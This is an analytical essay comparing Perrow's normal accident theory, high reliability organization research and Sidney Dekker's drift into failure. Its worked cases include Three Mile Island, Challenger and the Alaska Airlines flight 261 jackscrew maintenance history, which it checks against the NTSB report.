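# Sidney Dekker on normal accidents, high reliability organizations and drift into failure

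## Perrow's normal accidents and the high reliability reply

One of the longest disputes in safety science is whether good management can prevent catastrophes in technologies that could kill many people at once, such as nuclear power stations, chemical plants and missile warning systems. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the early 1980s that for some of these technologies it cannot. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that certain organizations run hazardous technologies year after year with almost no serious failures. Sidney Dekker, a safety scientist and former airline pilot, argues that organizations slide towards disaster through small decisions that each look sensible at the time. He calls this drift into failure, and he developed the idea partly from the two older positions and partly in opposition to them.

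### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's theory rests on two properties of a system, by which he means the machinery together with the people and procedures that run it. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of the system can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. In an example from Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, enlarged in 1999), the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis scraped a sunken wreck on the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The cargo affected the engines because they were close together, not because anyone had designed a link between them. Linear interactions, by contrast, follow the planned sequence or are at least easy to see, as when a crane operator sees that a load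 is about to drop on a boiler. Perrow says that most interactions in any system are linear, and that complex systems just have more of the other kind.

Tight coupling is a lack of slack. Processes cannot be delayed, steps must follow a fixed order, and a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. Designers have to build in any spare capacity, because there is no time to improvise it. A university is loosely coupled. It has many unexpected interactions, but if a teacher is absent someone else can take the class, and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision.

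When a system has both properties, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread faster than anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow calls this a normal accident, or system accident. He distinguishes it from a component failure accident, in which a part breaks or a person makes a mistake and the consequences are foreseeable.

Perrow uses "normal" to mean inherent in the system, not frequent. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he writes, and he expects system accidents to be rare. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, he says that none of the most famous disasters after 1984 (the Challenger space shuttle, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill) was truly a system accident, because in each case designers, managers and workers made large mistakes that they could have avoided. His claim of inevitability therefore covers a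 small class of events that excludes most of the catastrophes people remember.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow's inquiry began with the accident on 28 March 1979 at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear station in Pennsylvania. A reactor of this type has two water circuits. The first runs under high pressure and carries heat away from the core; the second takes up that heat in the steam generators and drives the turbine. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, traces what went wrong.

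The trouble probably began with a faulty valve that let water into the equipment for purifying the second circuit. The main pumps feeding the steam generators stopped, and the turbine shut down. Emergency pumps started, but two valves that someone had left closed after a routine test blocked their water. In this design the steam generators can boil dry in two or three minutes, while some other designs allow fifteen or thirty. Because the heat could not escape, pressure rose in the first circuit and a relief valve opened, as it should. The valve then stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water began to drain away.

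A light in the control room showed the valve as closed, but it registered only the signal sent to the valve, which had stayed open. Operators might have caught this from readings on the drain pipe, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and those readings were no longer reliable. Meanwhile, high-pressure pumps had come on automatically to inject fresh water. The crew now had conflicting indications, because pressure in the reactor was low but the level was rising in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the first circuit's pressure. No instrument measured the water level in the core directly. The crew had been trained to fear a completely full pressurizer, which can damage the system, so they cut the injection to about half, depriving the core of water it needed. So many alarms were going off that the operators had to silence some, and at one point the computer printout ran an hour and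 a half behind events. More than half the core melted, and all of it might have if someone new, who arrived about two hours into the accident, had not seen what the crew had missed.

Both of Perrow's properties are present here. The closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light were each minor, and the crew could have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced a situation that the crew could not understand, and the crew had only minutes to work it out.

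The presidential commission on the accident spread the blame widely but laid most of it on the operators, and Babcock & Wilcox, the firm that built the reactor, agreed. Perrow objects that cutting back the injection became an error only once people knew what kind of accident it was. But an earlier incident raises a harder objection to his own view. In September 1977 the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the injection. They avoided a serious accident because the reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox wrote memos urging a warning to other plants, but in what looks a lot like bad management, the company still had not sent one when the Three Mile Island accident happened a year and a half later.

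Perrow replies that warnings stand out only in hindsight. Utilities were sending the nuclear regulator some 2,000 event reports a year, and no one had a workable way to tell which mattered. He adds that when Babcock & Wilcox sent out new instructions, the instructions proved dangerous at another plant within months and had to be revised back towards the old ones. This is his best evidence, since it suggests that even a company that had heeded the warning might have exchanged one accident for another. The relief valve supports his case less, because such valves had failed at least eleven times at other plants, which makes the failure hard to call unforeseeable. He also concedes, in *Accidents, Normal*, that people at all levels of the company running the plant do not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. So although Three Mile Island shows clearly how a system accident unfolds,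 we can't infer from it whether a well-run plant would have had one.

### The grid and the management dilemma

Perrow charts technologies and organizations by complexity and coupling. Researchers at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, describe what he thinks each quarter of the chart requires of management. The table combines his chart with their description.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
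|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport, airways. Central control works. | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, missile early warning. Needs central control and local discretion at once. |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, trade schools, the post office. Either works. | Universities, mining, research firms. Local discretion works. |

The top right cell is the dangerous one, and Perrow's reason is as much organizational as technical. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast, only the people at the top can see the whole system, and everyone else has to carry out rehearsed responses without argument. But complex interactions require decentralized control, because only the people closest to the equipment are likely to understand a strange combination of small failures, and they need the freedom to diagnose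 it themselves and, if necessary, ignore the manual. Perrow reports returning to this problem endlessly and writes that "we could not find a way to have both." If he is right, better managers will not help much, since any way they organize gives up something the technology requires.

Adding safeguards may not help either. Each backup or alarm is one more component that can fail and interact with the rest, and automatic controls can hide a fault from operators by compensating for it. Perrow cites a Ranger moon probe that arrived with its power drained by a short circuit in a safety device, and the Chernobyl meltdown, which tests of a new safety system helped cause. The crew at Three Mile Island had no gauge for the water level in the core, yet a Babcock & Wilcox official was reluctant to recommend one because it would make other problems worse. Perrow says that backups and good training help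 prevent accidents, and these examples don't prove that safeguards do more harm than good overall. But he argues that safeguards cannot eliminate the risk in a complex system, and that past some point they increase it.

A system's position on Perrow's chart can also change. In 2004 gas escaped from a well beneath the Snorre A oil platform in the North Sea. Most people would have called the platform tightly coupled and only moderately complex. But once gas was bubbling up through the sea, supply ships could not bring the heavy drilling mud needed to control the well because they might ignite the gas, and the crew had shut down the main power for the same reason. SINTEF concludes that a system can become far more complex during an emergency, so it is risky to classify one by how it behaves on an ordinary day.

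Perrow's recommendations also depend on his judgment of how many people a technology could kill, including bystanders and future generations, and how costly it would be to do without it. He would abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power. He would restrict shipping and recombinant DNA research, because he thought their benefits too large to give up. He would keep and improve chemical plants, aviation and mining. Where abandoning a technology would go too far, *Accidents, Normal* proposes smaller installations, looser coupling, sites away from cities, and rules that make owners pay for accidents. He gives the example of pools of spent nuclear fuel, which there is no engineering reason to put on top of a reactor.

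Perrow later softened his view of nuclear plants, saying in IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident* that they "could be made safer than I had thought". But he kept his general thesis, repeating after the Fukushima disaster that normal accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems (Perrow, 2011).

### The Berkeley studies

A few years after Perrow's book appeared, a group at Berkeley noticed that some hazardous organizations were doing much better than his theory led them to expect. Its members included Todd La Porte, a political scientist who had flown attack aircraft for the Marine Corps; Gene Rochlin, originally a physicist; and Karlene Roberts, who studied behaviour in organizations. The psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. The group wanted to watch normal operations, whereas most research on dangerous technologies started from a disaster and worked backwards.

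Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, explains that the high reliability researchers deliberately looked for organizations that already met or surpassed what society demanded of them, rather than drawing a large sample to test which organizations were reliable. They started with the federal air traffic control system, the electricity operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the Enterprise and the Carl Vinson. They later added the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Over three years, three senior researchers went to sea on the carriers for five to ten days at a time. One might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and the third learned how the tower launched and recovered aircraft.

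A high reliability organization, or HRO, is one that could often have failed catastrophically but has very rarely done so. The group measured failures relative to activity, for instance as collisions per aircraft movement or outages per hour of service. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts repeats criteria that Rochlin listed in 1993. Two of them explain why HROs are unusual. An HRO cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more output, and it is reluctant to learn its main task by trial and error because it may not survive the first error.

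The researchers observed that in routine work decisions came down the hierarchy. When the pace rose or something went wrong, whoever had the relevant expertise made the decisions, regardless of rank, while managers watched and stepped in only if they saw trouble coming. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported in 1987 that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier's deck had the authority and the duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger. If this is accurate, Perrow was too quick to treat central control and local discretion as incompatible. An organization can have both by switching between them, provided its people have practised the switch and share enough training and outlook for their superiors to trust them with it.

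Roberts also matched specific measures to each of Perrow's two properties, as Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022) describe in *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*. The organization countered complexity by training its people continuously, designing jobs so that functions stayed separate, and relying on direct sources of information. The crew at Three Mile Island lacked such a source when they looked at the light for the relief valve. The organization countered tight coupling with redundancy, a differentiated hierarchy and bargaining. It countered the two properties in combination with redundancy, clear accountability and responsibility, and what Roberts called a culture of reliability.

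People provided much of this redundancy. On the carriers, a second crew member watched the first, and the ships used twenty different communication devices, from radios to sound-powered telephones. Perrow's complaint that backups add complexity applies best to hardware. A colleague watching can also notice something no designer thought of.

Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, another organizational researcher, later condensed the findings into five habits of thought, which they called mindful organizing:

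- Preoccupation with failure: people treat a near miss or a small lapse as a possible sign of weakness elsewhere, and do not take a run of success as proof of competence.
- Reluctance to simplify: they resist the first tidy explanation, and use job rotation, cross-checks and recruits with unusual backgrounds to keep other explanations alive.
- Sensitivity to operations: they work together to maintain a current picture of the whole operation, since no individual can hold it all.
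- Commitment to resilience: they prepare to contain errors and to improvise, on the assumption that prevention will sometimes fail.
- Deference to expertise: they let authority move to those who know most about the problem at hand.

The first two address the central point in Perrow's account of Three Mile Island. He thought operators would always fit strange signals into a familiar explanation, as the crew did when they blamed a pressure spike on a faulty instrument. Weick and Sutcliffe describe organizations that work hard to avoid this. Their claim is about how quickly people notice that they are surprised, so it does not require anyone to have foreseen the accident.

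La Porte warned in 1996 that the traits found in the case studies might be necessary for high reliability but not sufficient, and that they were not ready for other organizations to copy. The way the group picked its cases supports this warning. Roberts acknowledges that most such research starts with organizations the researchers already think reliable. Without a comparison group of organizations that trained just as hard and deferred to expertise just as readily but still failed, nobody can say how much these habits contributed. Roberts also notes that the group studied parts of organizations, such as flight operations on a carrier, and may have missed what the rest of the navy did to make them safe.

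The cases are also limited in what they can show against Perrow. His chart puts both power grids and airways on the linear side, outside the dangerous cell. He credits air traffic control with having reduced its complexity and coupling through better organization and technical fixes, so he can accept its good record. The Berkeley group regarded the organizations it studied as complex and tightly coupled. Part of the disagreement is therefore about where a system belongs on the chart, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure that. Diablo Canyon falls squarely in the dangerous cell, but a single nuclear plant without a catastrophe is roughly what Perrow's theory would predict too, given how rare he expects system accidents to be.

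### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to settle the matter in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He treated the Berkeley work as the optimistic theory and Perrow's as the pessimistic one, and asked which better explained the accidents and near misses he found. The subject was fair to the optimists, because the nuclear command had disciplined personnel and a great deal of redundancy, and had never started a nuclear war by accident.

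Two of his cases concern the safeguards themselves. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a bomber circling near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that its crew could confirm whether an attack had destroyed the station. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed on the ice nearby with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If a bomb had exploded and destroyed the radar, commanders in the United States would have seen much the same signs as they expected at the start of a Soviet attack.

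The other case, which *Normal Accidents* also describes, is a pair of false alarms in June 1980. Displays at some American command posts showed incoming missiles, and did so again three days later. NORAD, the command responsible for missile warning, eventually traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that routed its messages. To confirm that the channel was working, this equipment constantly sent a test message in the same format as a real warning, with a zero for the number of missiles. The chip had changed the zero to a two. NORAD's own headquarters had no monitor showing what the equipment was sending, much as the operators at Three Mile Island could see only the signal sent to the valve.

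A defender of high reliability can point out that the system caught the mistake. Satellites and radar showed no launches, and on the second occasion NORAD established in under three minutes that the alarm was false. Sagan gave more weight to what happened between incidents. According to Perrow's summary in *Accidents, Normal*, Sagan found that training was often ineffective, that organizations frequently failed to learn from accidents or drew the wrong lessons, and that group interests, production pressures and "macho" values took priority over safety. Sagan judged that Perrow's theory fitted the record better, and he added to it an account of how rival interests inside an organization keep it from learning, which Perrow had said little about.

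The record is less conclusive than this verdict suggests. Both theories predict many small failures and few disasters, and the disaster that would have decided between them never happened. The nuclear command was also not among the organizations the Berkeley group had identified as highly reliable. Sagan's findings are evidence against the idea that discipline and redundancy are enough to make an organization safe, but La Porte did not hold that idea either. The findings also do not explain why the carriers did so well.

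## Dekker's account of drift and its debts to Rasmussen and Vaughan

Dekker tries to explain disasters such as Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl with his idea of drift. Perrow had set these three aside because people there had made large, avoidable mistakes, and the Berkeley group had chosen organizations that had no such disasters. Dekker asks how competent people, overseen by a regulator, come to make such mistakes while believing that they are doing ordinary work. Much of his answer comes from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and the American sociologist Diane Vaughan.

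### Rasmussen's migration model

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on court reports about several disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in England and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in Belgium. He argued that the organizations involved had moved steadily towards an accident under heavy pressure to cut costs, and that the disasters were not caused by independent failures that happened to coincide.

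Rasmussen pictures work as a space with three boundaries. Beyond one the organization goes out of business, beyond another the workload is more than people will accept, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. No instruction settles every detail of a job, so people inside the space have a good deal of freedom and keep trying small variations, which he compares to the random jostling of gas molecules. On their own, these variations would have no overall direction. But managers press for efficiency, which pushes work away from economic failure, and workers look for easier ways to do things, which pushes it away from overload. Both pressures tend to push work towards the safety boundary, so the variations add up to a migration in that direction without anyone having to decide to be less safe. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while someone keeps them up.

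The safety boundary is also the hardest of the three to see. Accounts show when a company is losing money, and overworked people know they are overworked. But hazardous operations have several layers of defence, so when someone lets one lapse, usually nothing happens. How close one person is to the boundary also depends on which defences people elsewhere have let lapse. The Zeebrugge ferry capsized in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Rasmussen traces the accident to decisions about berths, passenger numbers, truck loads, crew working patterns and sailing times, which different departments made at different times. Each department was trying to be efficient within its own area, and none could see the combined effect of the decisions. He concludes that without the final mistake, another would very likely have triggered the accident later.

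Rasmussen's model is qualitative. He gives no general measure of how far an organization is from the safety boundary, and *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a text from an online course, adds that the boundary is blurred and can move. His evidence also has the opposite bias to that of the Berkeley group, which started from successes. He started from disasters, so he cannot say how many companies faced the same pressures and stayed well away from the boundary.

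### Vaughan and the O-rings

Rasmussen explains why work moves towards danger. He says less about why experienced people can see a warning sign and carry on. Vaughan took up that question in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of the shuttle's booster rockets, and under the design, hot gas was not supposed to erode them. According to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, they were damaged on 14 of the 24 earlier flights. Vaughan found that NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, responded in much the same way each time. Engineers reported the damage as a possible danger, then tested and calculated how much damage a ring could take. Because a ring could take more than they had seen so far, and a second ring stood behind the first, they classed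 the risk as acceptable and the shuttle flew. Its safe return then counted as evidence for that judgment. When a ring next came back damaged, people compared the damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original requirement that there be none. Vaughan calls this normalization of deviance.

The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. They suspected that cold impaired the seals but had little data to prove it. NASA's managers challenged them, and Thiokol's own managers withdrew the advice.

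Vaughan concluded that managers had largely followed the rules, rather than knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. NASA had a formal procedure for waiving a requirement and its managers used it, and even the meeting that night kept to the agency's usual standards of evidence. *Rasmussen and practical drift* describes NASA's people as having far exceeded their own basic safety rules. This seems to contradict Vaughan, but it was mainly the joint that departed from the standard, and people followed the approved procedure for deciding what to do about it. If Vaughan is right, stricter enforcement of the procedures would probably not have stopped the launch.

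Both accounts have roots in *Man-made Disasters* (1978) by the British sociologist Barry Turner. He described an incubation period before a disaster, in which errors and odd events build up unnoticed because they do not fit what people in the organization believe about its hazards.

### Dekker's five features

In *Why we need new accident models* (2004), Dekker combined Rasmussen's ideas of the pressure and the boundary with Vaughan's point that each step that turns out well becomes the baseline for the next. His book *Drift into Failure* (2011) set out five features of drift, which he restated in *Drifting into failure* (2013).

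Scarcity and competition push organizations toward failure. An organization has to be safe and also stay in business. The balance shifts toward savings because people can measure them at once, for example when a flight arrives early or an aircraft spends fewer days in the hangar, but have no comparable measure of how much safety they gave up. If the aircraft lands safely, they tend to assume that the decision was safe. It may have been, or there may have been some margin left that they didn't know about.

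The second feature is that drift happens in small steps, each so close to the last accepted practice that nobody thinks it worth reporting.

Sensitivity to initial conditions is a term from chaos theory for the way tiny differences at the start can grow until prediction fails. Dekker's example is NASA's decision to treat foam falling off the shuttle's fuel tank as a maintenance problem and no longer as a flight safety issue. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged the shuttle Columbia, which burned up on re-entry. The example shows that a quiet administrative change can have grave consequences later, which is a weaker claim than the term suggests and doesn't need chaos theory to explain it.

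Dekker uses the term "unruly technology" for technology that behaves in use in ways no one could learn by studying it in isolation. His example is the Gaussian copula, a formula published in 2000 for estimating whether loans would default together. It was elegant and worked well in isolation. Then banks, ratings agencies and regulators all came to rely on it, and in Dekker's account it helped cause the financial crisis of 2008.

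The last feature is that the protective structure contributes to drift. This is Dekker's term for the regulators, committees, rules and checks meant to keep an operation safe. These bodies have tight budgets and conflicting goals too. They can come to share the operator's idea of what is normal, and then their approval makes each step look sound. Rasmussen had described something similar in shipping, where owners influenced the societies that classify ships. Dekker goes further and treats it as a general feature of drift.

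### Alaska Airlines 261

Dekker's main example is the crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261 into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000, which killed all 88 people aboard. The aircraft was an MD-80, a series developed from the Douglas DC-9 of 1965. In the tail, a motor turns a long vertical screw, which moves up or down through a fixed nut and tilts the tailplane. The nut is made of softer metal than the screw and wears, so mechanics must keep it greased and periodically measure the play between the two. On flight 261 the nut's threads had worn away, and the pilots lost control of the aircraft's pitch.

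According to Dekker, Douglas recommended greasing the jackscrew every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1985 the interval at Alaska Airlines was 700 hours. It then rose to 1,000, 1,200 and 1,600 hours, and in 1996 to eight months, or about 2,550 hours. The interval between wear checks grew from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. Each extension made sense to the people who decided on it, but together the extensions led to the crash of the aircraft.

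The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean* (2003), gives a somewhat different history. The table shows the intervals in flight hours, some of which are approximate because Alaska set them in months. A dash means the report lists no change that year.

| Year | Greasing at Alaska | Greasing, maker's advice | Wear check at Alaska | Wear check, maker's advice |
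|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | 600–900 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| 1987 | 500 | 600–900 | – | 7,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 600–900 | 6,400 | 7,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 600–900 | – | 7,000 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 600–900 | – | 7,000 |
| 1996 | 2,550 | 3,600 | 9,550 | 7,000–7,200 |

Dekker's greasing interval of 300 to 350 hours comes from the DC-9's certification documents. Douglas recommended 600 to 900 hours in the maintenance plan it gave airlines, so Alaska was following the advice in 1985. Alaska's greasing interval fell to 500 hours in 1987, but Dekker says it rose to 1,000 that year. The 2,500-hour interval was the time between major maintenance visits. Alaska did the wear check at every second visit, so the wear check interval was already 5,000 hours in 1985. With these corrections, the greasing interval grew about fivefold from its lowest point and the wear check interval roughly doubled. That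 is still a lot of drift, but it was less steep than in Dekker's version and not always in the same direction.

The table also contains some of the best evidence for his point about protective structures. From 1988 to 1996 Alaska greased its jackscrews less often than the manufacturer advised. The recommended interval then rose to 3,600 hours, which put the airline back within it even though Alaska had just lengthened its own interval again. The new figure came from an industry review chaired by an official of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator. The reviewers extended a package of maintenance tasks without analysing each one, did not consider the earlier figure of 600 to 900 hours, and did not consult the design engineers. Alaska then cited the new figure to the FAA to justify its own extension. When it asked to lengthen its major maintenance interval, which also determined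 how often the wear check was done, it showed the FAA records from five aircraft and did not examine the wear check separately. The NTSB concluded that the airline and the regulator had apparently taken the lack of recorded trouble with the jackscrew as reason enough. This is an example of the feedback imbalance, and it was worse because mechanics did not have to record wear readings that were within limits, so nobody could look up how fast a nut was wearing.

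The board was much harsher about the regulator than Dekker is. Its acting chairwoman said that the FAA had "failed miserably" (The Seattle Times, *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash*, 2002), and the board found that FAA surveillance of the airline had been deficient for at least several years. Dekker accepts that such faults look obvious in hindsight, but he objects that listing them doesn't explain why nobody treated them as faults at the time.

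But the longer intervals alone did not wear out the nut. The NTSB reasoned that if greasing every 2,550 hours had been too infrequent, the nuts on all of Alaska's MD-80s would have worn excessively, and they had not. Someone had skipped or botched at least this aircraft's last greasing, four months before the crash, and probably earlier ones too. The mechanic responsible for the last one thought the job took about an hour, while Boeing, which had taken over the manufacturer, estimated four and a half. Investigators found only dried residue in the nut's grease passage. The extensions removed the margin that would have made a bad greasing harmless, along with a chance to discover the wear in time.

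Dekker wants to get beyond explanations such as poor work on a single part, so he replies by describing how the work was done. At San Francisco, where this aircraft was last greased, mechanics often did the job at night, outdoors, from the basket of a lift truck, sometimes in the rain. They reached in through openings so small that a hand blocked the view. One had started wearing a head lamp. All this was normal, so no one would have thought of reporting it as an incident. This persuasively explains why reports did not reveal the danger. The conditions may also help explain the poor greasing. A mechanic who had greased the same aircraft at Oakland, where he could stand on a platform inside a hangar, told investigators that he always applied more grease than he needed to. But two mechanics are too few to show how much the conditions mattered.

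### Whether anyone broke the rules

Dekker writes of the lengthening intervals between wear checks: "No rules were violated, no laws broken." This is roughly right about the intervals, because the FAA accepted or approved the 1996 extensions. However, the manufacturer advised a wear check every 30 months or about 7,000 flight hours, whichever came first, and Alaska kept the 30-month limit but dropped the flight-hour limit while flying its aircraft more. The NTSB called this a poor maintenance decision. If Alaska had kept the flight-hour limit, mechanics would have checked the jackscrew at least 1,800 flight hours before the crash.

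The statement does not describe Alaska Airlines accurately. In 1997 the airline changed the type of grease without the signatures and internal approval that its procedures required, although the NTSB found that the new grease did not cause the wear. Its only tool for checking wear did not match the manufacturer's drawing and could understate wear. After the crash, FAA inspectors reported that people at the company were not following its procedures. Alaska Airlines is therefore a weaker example than Challenger of a disaster among people who follow the rules.

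A dispute in September 1997 supports Dekker's account better. During the aircraft's last wear check, at Oakland, a mechanic and an inspector measured 0.040 inches of play, the maximum allowed. They wrote an order to replace the nut, and a supervisor signed it. Alaska had no spare in stock, and the shift handover notes include the word "PANIC" beside the ordering of parts and a warning that the aircraft might not leave on time. Three days after the first measurement, the lead mechanic on another shift crossed out the order and asked for a new check. A different pair measured 0.033 inches five times, and the aircraft went back into service. The NTSB later found that this kind of check could be wrong by as much as 0.030 inches, so neither measurement was very reliable.

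The lead mechanic argued that nobody should have written the order, since the reading was within the limit, and by the rules he was correct. But the designers had expected play of only 0.0265 inches after 30,000 flight hours, and this aircraft had flown 17,699, so even the lower reading was well above their prediction. The limit of 0.040 dated from 1967, when several early DC-9s showed wear at more than five times the expected rate. Douglas hardened the screw, introduced the wear check and raised the allowed play. These were reasonable engineering responses, as the O-ring tests were. Thirty years later the limit had replaced the prediction as the standard of what was normal, as Vaughan's theory would lead us to expect.

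### Whether drift is visible from inside

In 2004 Dekker adopted Rasmussen's picture almost unchanged. He described drift as movement towards the edge of a safety envelope, and wanted organizations to learn to recognize the boundary and steer back from it. He already thought that the direction of drift was hard to detect, perhaps especially for insiders, though a direction that is hard to detect can still be real.

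The 2011 book apparently goes further. According to a reader's notes, published as *Drift Into Failure by Sidney Dekker*, it keeps Rasmussen's three boundaries but treats drift as "a construct in retrospect", or at most as something an outsider can read into events. The notes also describe drift as invisible from the inside. In their account, a complex system just adapts to recent events, and we add the story of decline. Dekker similarly writes in 2013 that a "retrospective outsider" can see the evidence of worsening decisions.

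These positions are hard to reconcile. If there is a safety boundary and work is getting closer to it, the direction is a fact whether or not anyone notices. But if the direction exists only in the story people tell later, no one can be shown it beforehand, and Rasmussen's main recommendation, to make the boundary visible to the people doing the work, would have no purpose.

The jackscrew is evidence against the stronger view. The threads were getting thinner, and in 1997 someone at the airline measured the wear and asked for a new part. He told investigators that he had never seen one so worn, even on aircraft three times as old. Hindsight may have affected his memory, but the replacement order is dated the day of the check.

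Hindsight makes drift seem tidier than it was. Dekker's list of ever longer intervals shows the greasing interval rising in 1987, when it actually got shorter. He also does not compare jackscrew maintenance with other tasks that airlines may have spaced out without harm. In a passage quoted in *Rasmussen and practical drift*, Erik Hollnagel, a fellow researcher in resilience engineering, argues that variation in how people work normally leads to a "drift to success".

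The milder view fits the evidence better. Some people at Alaska Airlines could see that one nut was badly worn, but hardly anyone was in a position to see how the greasing, the wear checks and the manufacturer's advice were changing together. The milder view also fits Dekker's 2013 recommendation to bring in people from other workplaces to question what insiders have come to regard as normal. These outsiders would be of little use if they could recognize drift only after the accident.

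## Where Dekker agrees and disagrees with the two schools

Much of Dekker's explanation for why people inside an organization can hardly see drift comes from Perrow. In his 2004 paper, Dekker credits Perrow with showing that the more complex a system is, the less anyone, insider or outsider, can see of it as a whole.

He also agrees about slack. According to the reader's notes in *Drift Into Failure by Sidney Dekker*, he warns against fully optimizing an operation, because a small disturbance can become a large event when there is no margin left to absorb it. This lack of margin is close to what Perrow means by tight coupling, but Perrow attributes it mostly to the technology, since a chemical reaction cannot be paused. Dekker adds that managers also remove slack, a little at a time, because it costs money and seems to do nothing.

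Perrow and Dekker also agree that protective measures can add danger. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, on failures in which one cause disables several safeguards at once. Engineers had tried to prevent these failures by adding components, and Hagen concluded that the added complexity was their main source. *The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) applies the same reasoning to organizations. Every new barrier, procedure or specialist job creates new relationships with everything already in the organization, and these can also go wrong. People who think accidents come from broken parts will want spare parts and extra barriers, which would add more of these relationships.

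### Two ideas of complexity

Perrow looks for complexity in how a system is arranged: which parts sit close together, which share a supply, and what the operators cannot observe directly. An analyst can study a plant and place it on Perrow's chart. Dekker's idea of complexity owes more to his co-author Paul Cilliers, a South African philosopher. Dekker distinguishes complicated systems from complex ones. A jet airliner is complicated because it has a huge number of parts, but engineers can take it apart, put it back together and in principle describe it completely. It becomes part of a complex system once airlines fly it, with tired crews, uneven training, different languages and local habits that depart from the manual. Such a system is open to influences that no engineer specified, so it is hard to say where it ends. The people in it respond to what they can see from their position and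 cannot know all the effects of what they do.

A complex system's history also helps to explain how it behaves now. Dekker and colleagues use the example of Singapore Airlines flight 006, which tried to take off from a closed runway at Taipei in 2000. Poor lighting and signs had contributed to the crew's mistake, and one important taxiway light had burnt out. They trace the problem back to the Chinese civil war, whose aftermath kept Taiwan out of the United Nations, so that the international rules on airport lighting did not formally apply there. The example illustrates the idea well, but it also shows a weakness. They do not show that the lights at Taipei were worse than at airports bound by the rules, and an explanation that goes back from a burnt-out light to a civil war needs some reason to stop there. They accept that no objective procedure can settle which account of an accident is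 correct, but they deny that all accounts are equally good.

In *Debates and politics in safety science*, Torgeir Haavik (2021) draws a similar contrast between Perrow and resilience engineering, Dekker's own school. Haavik says that Perrow treats complexity as static, so that he can plot it on a scale. Hollnagel writes instead of "intractable" systems, which people only partly understand and which may change before anyone has finished describing them.

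This is a little unfair to Perrow. He says that the environment can cause unplanned interactions in even the most linear system, and that air traffic control became less complex over time. *Normal Accidents* opens with a morning on which a cracked coffee pot, keys locked indoors, a neighbour's dead generator and a bus strike combine to make someone miss an interview. Nobody would have thought these things were connected beforehand. "The system is suddenly more tightly coupled than we had realized," he writes. Perrow knows that complexity and coupling can change. Dekker adds an account of how ordinary decisions change them between accidents, which Perrow says much less about.

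### Whether Alaska 261 was a normal accident

Perrow would probably call the crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261 a component failure accident rather than a normal accident, even though he puts aircraft in the most dangerous part of his chart. One part wore out, and the designers understood the danger. The earlier DC-8 had two jackscrews, and on the later aircraft the designers ran a tube through the single screw as a backup. The tube also failed on flight 261.

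The maintenance failures, such as the long intervals and the poor greasing, do not make it a normal accident, even though Perrow counts procedures, operators and supplies among a system's components. These failures all made the same foreseeable result more likely, rather than combining in a mysterious way. The airline also had more than two years after the last wear check to discover it, while the crew at Three Mile Island had minutes.

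Dekker thinks that the simplicity of the part is misleading. In 2004 he described the bodies that helped to set its maintenance intervals. An industry group first wrote maintenance guidance with the Boeing 747 in mind. Its successors produced new versions in 1970 and 1980 and revised the 1980 version twice. Review boards used this guidance for each type of aircraft, while industry committees, often headed by a regulator, directed working groups on particular tasks. Membership changed from year to year, and everyone worked from incomplete experience because nobody was collecting the wear readings. It is hard to see how any of these people could have known how a new interval would combine with one airline's flying hours and a mechanic greasing by feel in the rain. In Dekker's view, this whole arrangement, more than the nut, "had to carry the load" and failed to do so.

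So a part that is simple in Perrow's sense depended on a maintenance system that is complex in Dekker's. This lets Dekker explain many disasters that Perrow sets aside, but it makes his theory less useful for deciding which risks to address first. Perrow's chart identifies the technologies to worry about most, and it could turn out to be wrong about one of them. Dekker writes that "all open systems are continually adrift inside their safety envelopes." If that is true, a regulator can't use the fact that an organization is drifting to decide whether to inspect it first.

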